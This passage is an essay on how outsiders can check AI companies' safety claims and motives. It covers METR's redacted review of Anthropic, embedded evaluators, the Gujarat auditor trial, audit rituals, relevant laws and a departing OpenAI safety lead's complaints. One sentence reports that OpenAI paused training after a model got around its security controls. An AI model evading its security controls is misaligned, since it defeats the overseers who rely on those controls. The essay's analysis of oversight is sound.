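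Anthropic doesn't seem to have used the redactions to suppress unwelcome conclusions, since METR was able to publish that the company had understated its acceleration. But Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later that month, and some investors would have welcomed the news that it was improving its models twice as fast as before.

Readers have to trust Anthropic to have given METR accurate data and redacted only what it needed to. They also have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they can't see. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, that its own team disagreed, and that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Thezvi wants Congress to demand the full report, and repeats the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic. Unlike METR, Congress could then question the company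 about the missing evidence and decide what to do about the answers.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

In October Anthropic also gave METR a longer-term role as an embedded evaluator, which McCandlish described as separate from the investigation of its research. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

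Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- At the lowest tier, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this tier.
- At the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still redact parts of a report, but the evaluators can challenge the redactions publicly.
- At the highest tier, which METR has, they get access like an employee's and similar rights to publish.

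Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, and can require only narrowly defined redactions. These terms, at least as stated, put METR in a stronger position than it had in the earlier investigation. Days before, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that Anthropic had become more open during the talks.

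An embedded evaluator can watch events as they happen, so staff have less opportunity to tidy up the records first. If she sees the test results arrive on Monday and the launch date change on Tuesday, she doesn't need to reconstruct the order from old emails. She would still miss some evidence of motive. The risk assessment teams may not attend the meetings where executives discuss revenue, and the ban on privileged information covers legal advice about liability. A company that held back a model mainly because its lawyers were worried could keep that from her without breaking the agreement.

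### Who chooses the auditor, and who pays?

Experts quoted by CNA worry about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own evaluators. The best evidence that this matters comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that requires some polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

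Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring more honest auditors.

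These figures also show that a clean report was weak evidence that a factory met the limit. Suppose that auditors under the old system never accused a factory that met the limit. Then 93 of every 100 factories got a clean report but only 41 deserved one, so a clean report would have raised a reader's confidence that a factory met the limit from 41% to only 44%. If the new system cut the 52 false reports by 80%, about 10 would remain, and a clean report would raise that confidence to 80%.

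Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, although the legal limits hadn't changed. The trial introduced the new rules together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

KSL reports that METR lives on donations and doesn't accept payment for this work, though AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. That puts it in a better position than the old Gujarat auditors. But like them, it was chosen by the company it evaluates, and Anthropic could choose somebody else next time. METR also needs access to AI models to do its work, so a company can put pressure on it without paying it. METR's criticisms of Anthropic are good evidence that it resists such pressure, but we can't infer much from them about evaluators that the companies may choose later.

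Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections that resemble the Gujarat reforms. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit, standard contracts would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between auditing and working for those companies. A separate body would check the auditors. Its task would be harder than that of the engineers in Gujarat, who could measure the same chimney again, because it couldn't repeat a board meeting to check an auditor's account of it.

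### When an audit becomes a ritual

The accounting scholar Michael Power raised a more general objection in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). In the 1980s and 1990s, British governments extended auditing from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that auditors often couldn't judge the work itself, so they examined the organisation's own systems for checking it. Organisations responded by producing the records that auditors wanted. The audits reassured the public, but they might show little about how well staff taught or treated patients. When a scandal revealed this, people usually demanded more auditing.

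An auditor could easily confirm that an AI company followed its procedures without learning why it launched a product. Suppose the company's framework requires a safety committee to meet, consider the test results and sign a form before a launch. The auditor confirms that the committee did all three, but doesn't learn that the sales team had fixed the launch date months before, or that nobody on the committee thought it could say no. The audit would then make the company's motive harder to judge, because it would make a pretext more believable.

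The original audits in Gujarat fit Power's description well, but the reformed ones don't, since they made auditors more truthful and factories cleaner. The reforms worked because someone could measure the pollution and catch a false report. METR likewise estimated Anthropic's pace of progress instead of just confirming that Anthropic had a procedure for estimating it. Power's objection is more serious when an auditor has only the company's records to go on, as she usually does when trying to establish why managers made a decision.

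Brundage and colleagues also worry that AI audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise". One precaution would be to let auditors change their questions without notice. A company that knows its auditor will ask for the committee's minutes can prepare them, but it would be less ready for an unexpected request for every version of the launch calendar.

### What the law can compel

Anthropic let METR in voluntarily and could have refused. Several laws give outsiders something stronger than an invitation.

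| Law | What it adds | Which claims it reaches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, on false statements | Penalties for materially false or misleading claims about catastrophic risk or compliance with a safety framework | Facts and compliance | It excuses reasonable statements made in good faith |
| California's SB 53, on whistleblowers | Protection for staff who report grave dangers or violations of the law | Anything the employee saw or heard | It covers mainly staff who work on serious safety risks |
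| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits | Facts, compliance and the order of events | The result depends on the auditor's access and independence |
| The EU's AI Act | Power to demand documents and evaluate models | Facts, compliance and the order of events | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
| US securities law | Liability for misleading investors | Facts and, to some extent, stated reasons | The falsehood has to matter to investors |

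SB 53 could punish the hypothetical company for inventing a test result, but it is less clear that it could do so for failing to mention the chip shortage. A prosecutor would have to show that the omission made the statement materially misleading about how the company manages catastrophic risk, and the company could reply that everything it said about the danger was true and reasonable.

The European Commission has more power to find out. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models and test the models itself or through independent experts. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion. Three per cent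 of that alone would be $489 million, while SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. But the Commission enforces rules about documentation, safety and copyright, and a company that meets them doesn't have to explain why it withheld a model.

Illinois relies on audits, so its approach is only as informative as those audits. Gujarat shows that it matters who selects the auditor, who pays and whether anyone repeats the audit.

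Securities law comes closest to treating a stated reason as something that can be true or false. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors urged minority shareholders to accept a merger at $42 a share, which the directors called a high value. A shareholder argued that they didn't believe this and had gone along with the merger to keep their seats on the board. The Supreme Court held that directors who give a reason are making a factual claim about why they acted, and that they can be liable if they knowingly give a false one. But it also held that the statement must mislead people about its subject, in this case the value of the shares, so a hidden motive is not enough by itself. The jury thought the shares were worth $60. The shareholder eventually lost on other grounds.

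That case concerned the rules for shareholder votes, but its reasoning shows how difficult a claim about motive would be. If the AI company's model really was dangerous, a shareholder who proved that the company withheld it because of the chip shortage would have proved only a hidden motive. She might do better to argue that the company's explanation concealed the shortage itself, since investors care whether a company can serve its customers. If her case survived a motion to dismiss, she could also demand internal documents, as Musk did.

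Companies also choose their words more carefully when investors can sue. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that using AI to speed up its research might improve its models' capabilities faster than it could develop safety measures for them. Its concession about the threshold also came in a filing. Because a warning helps protect a company from lawsuits, the company has an incentive to disclose a risk even if doing so makes it look less responsible. These filings are therefore better evidence about the danger than about the company's principles.

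### What insiders can add

Employees can know things that their organisation never records. David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years before resigning in the autumn of 2026. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases and helped draft OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. On 3 October he published an essay in *The Atlantic*, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

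OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing models, seeing what goes wrong and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection and slower planning. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) also reports his complaint that rushing from one launch to the next leaves OpenAI too little room for care.

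Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesman, replied that the company was working to keep its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. He said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening its security, monitoring and work with outside evaluators.

Outsiders can partly check this reply. OpenAI had indeed just paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It paused training after a model got around its security controls, which fits Robinson's description of a company that learns from its failures. The decision to shelve Astra fits that description less well, because OpenAI found the problems in its own tests and acted before customers had the model.

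Most of the dispute is about whether iterative deployment is a good policy, not whether OpenAI sincerely believes in it. Robinson's complaint about the pace of launches is more relevant to motive, because it suggests that OpenAI sometimes put the launch schedule ahead of the care its published policies call for. An auditor who read only those policies might miss this. But "culture" is a broad accusation, and his complaint would be stronger evidence if he named a launch that went ahead over a specific objection, because someone could then check his account against the records.

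Robinson has some credibility because he is criticising a system he helped to build. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said he alone decided to speak out. The firm may have influenced how he presented his complaint, but he doesn't seem to have invented it for the occasion. Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* cites a September post in which he acknowledged that OpenAI was changing rapidly but was unsure whether this was "fast enough".

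Former employees aren't a representative sample, because satisfied people rarely resign and publish an essay about it. Current employees have reasons to stay quiet, such as protecting their jobs and shares. Around the time Robinson left, OpenAI also parted with three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which covered his resignation, reported no connection between the two. Even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, their colleagues may have become more careful about what they say to outsiders.

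SB 53 wouldn't protect everything Robinson did. It protects employees who report to the authorities, or to suitable people inside the company, that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger or that the company has broken the law. It wouldn't cover a magazine essay about a company's culture. Anonymous interviews with an auditor would suit complaints about culture better, because an employee could describe how managers talk about a launch without resigning or accusing anyone of a crime. In October METR proposed that AI companies let evaluators interview their staff in private.
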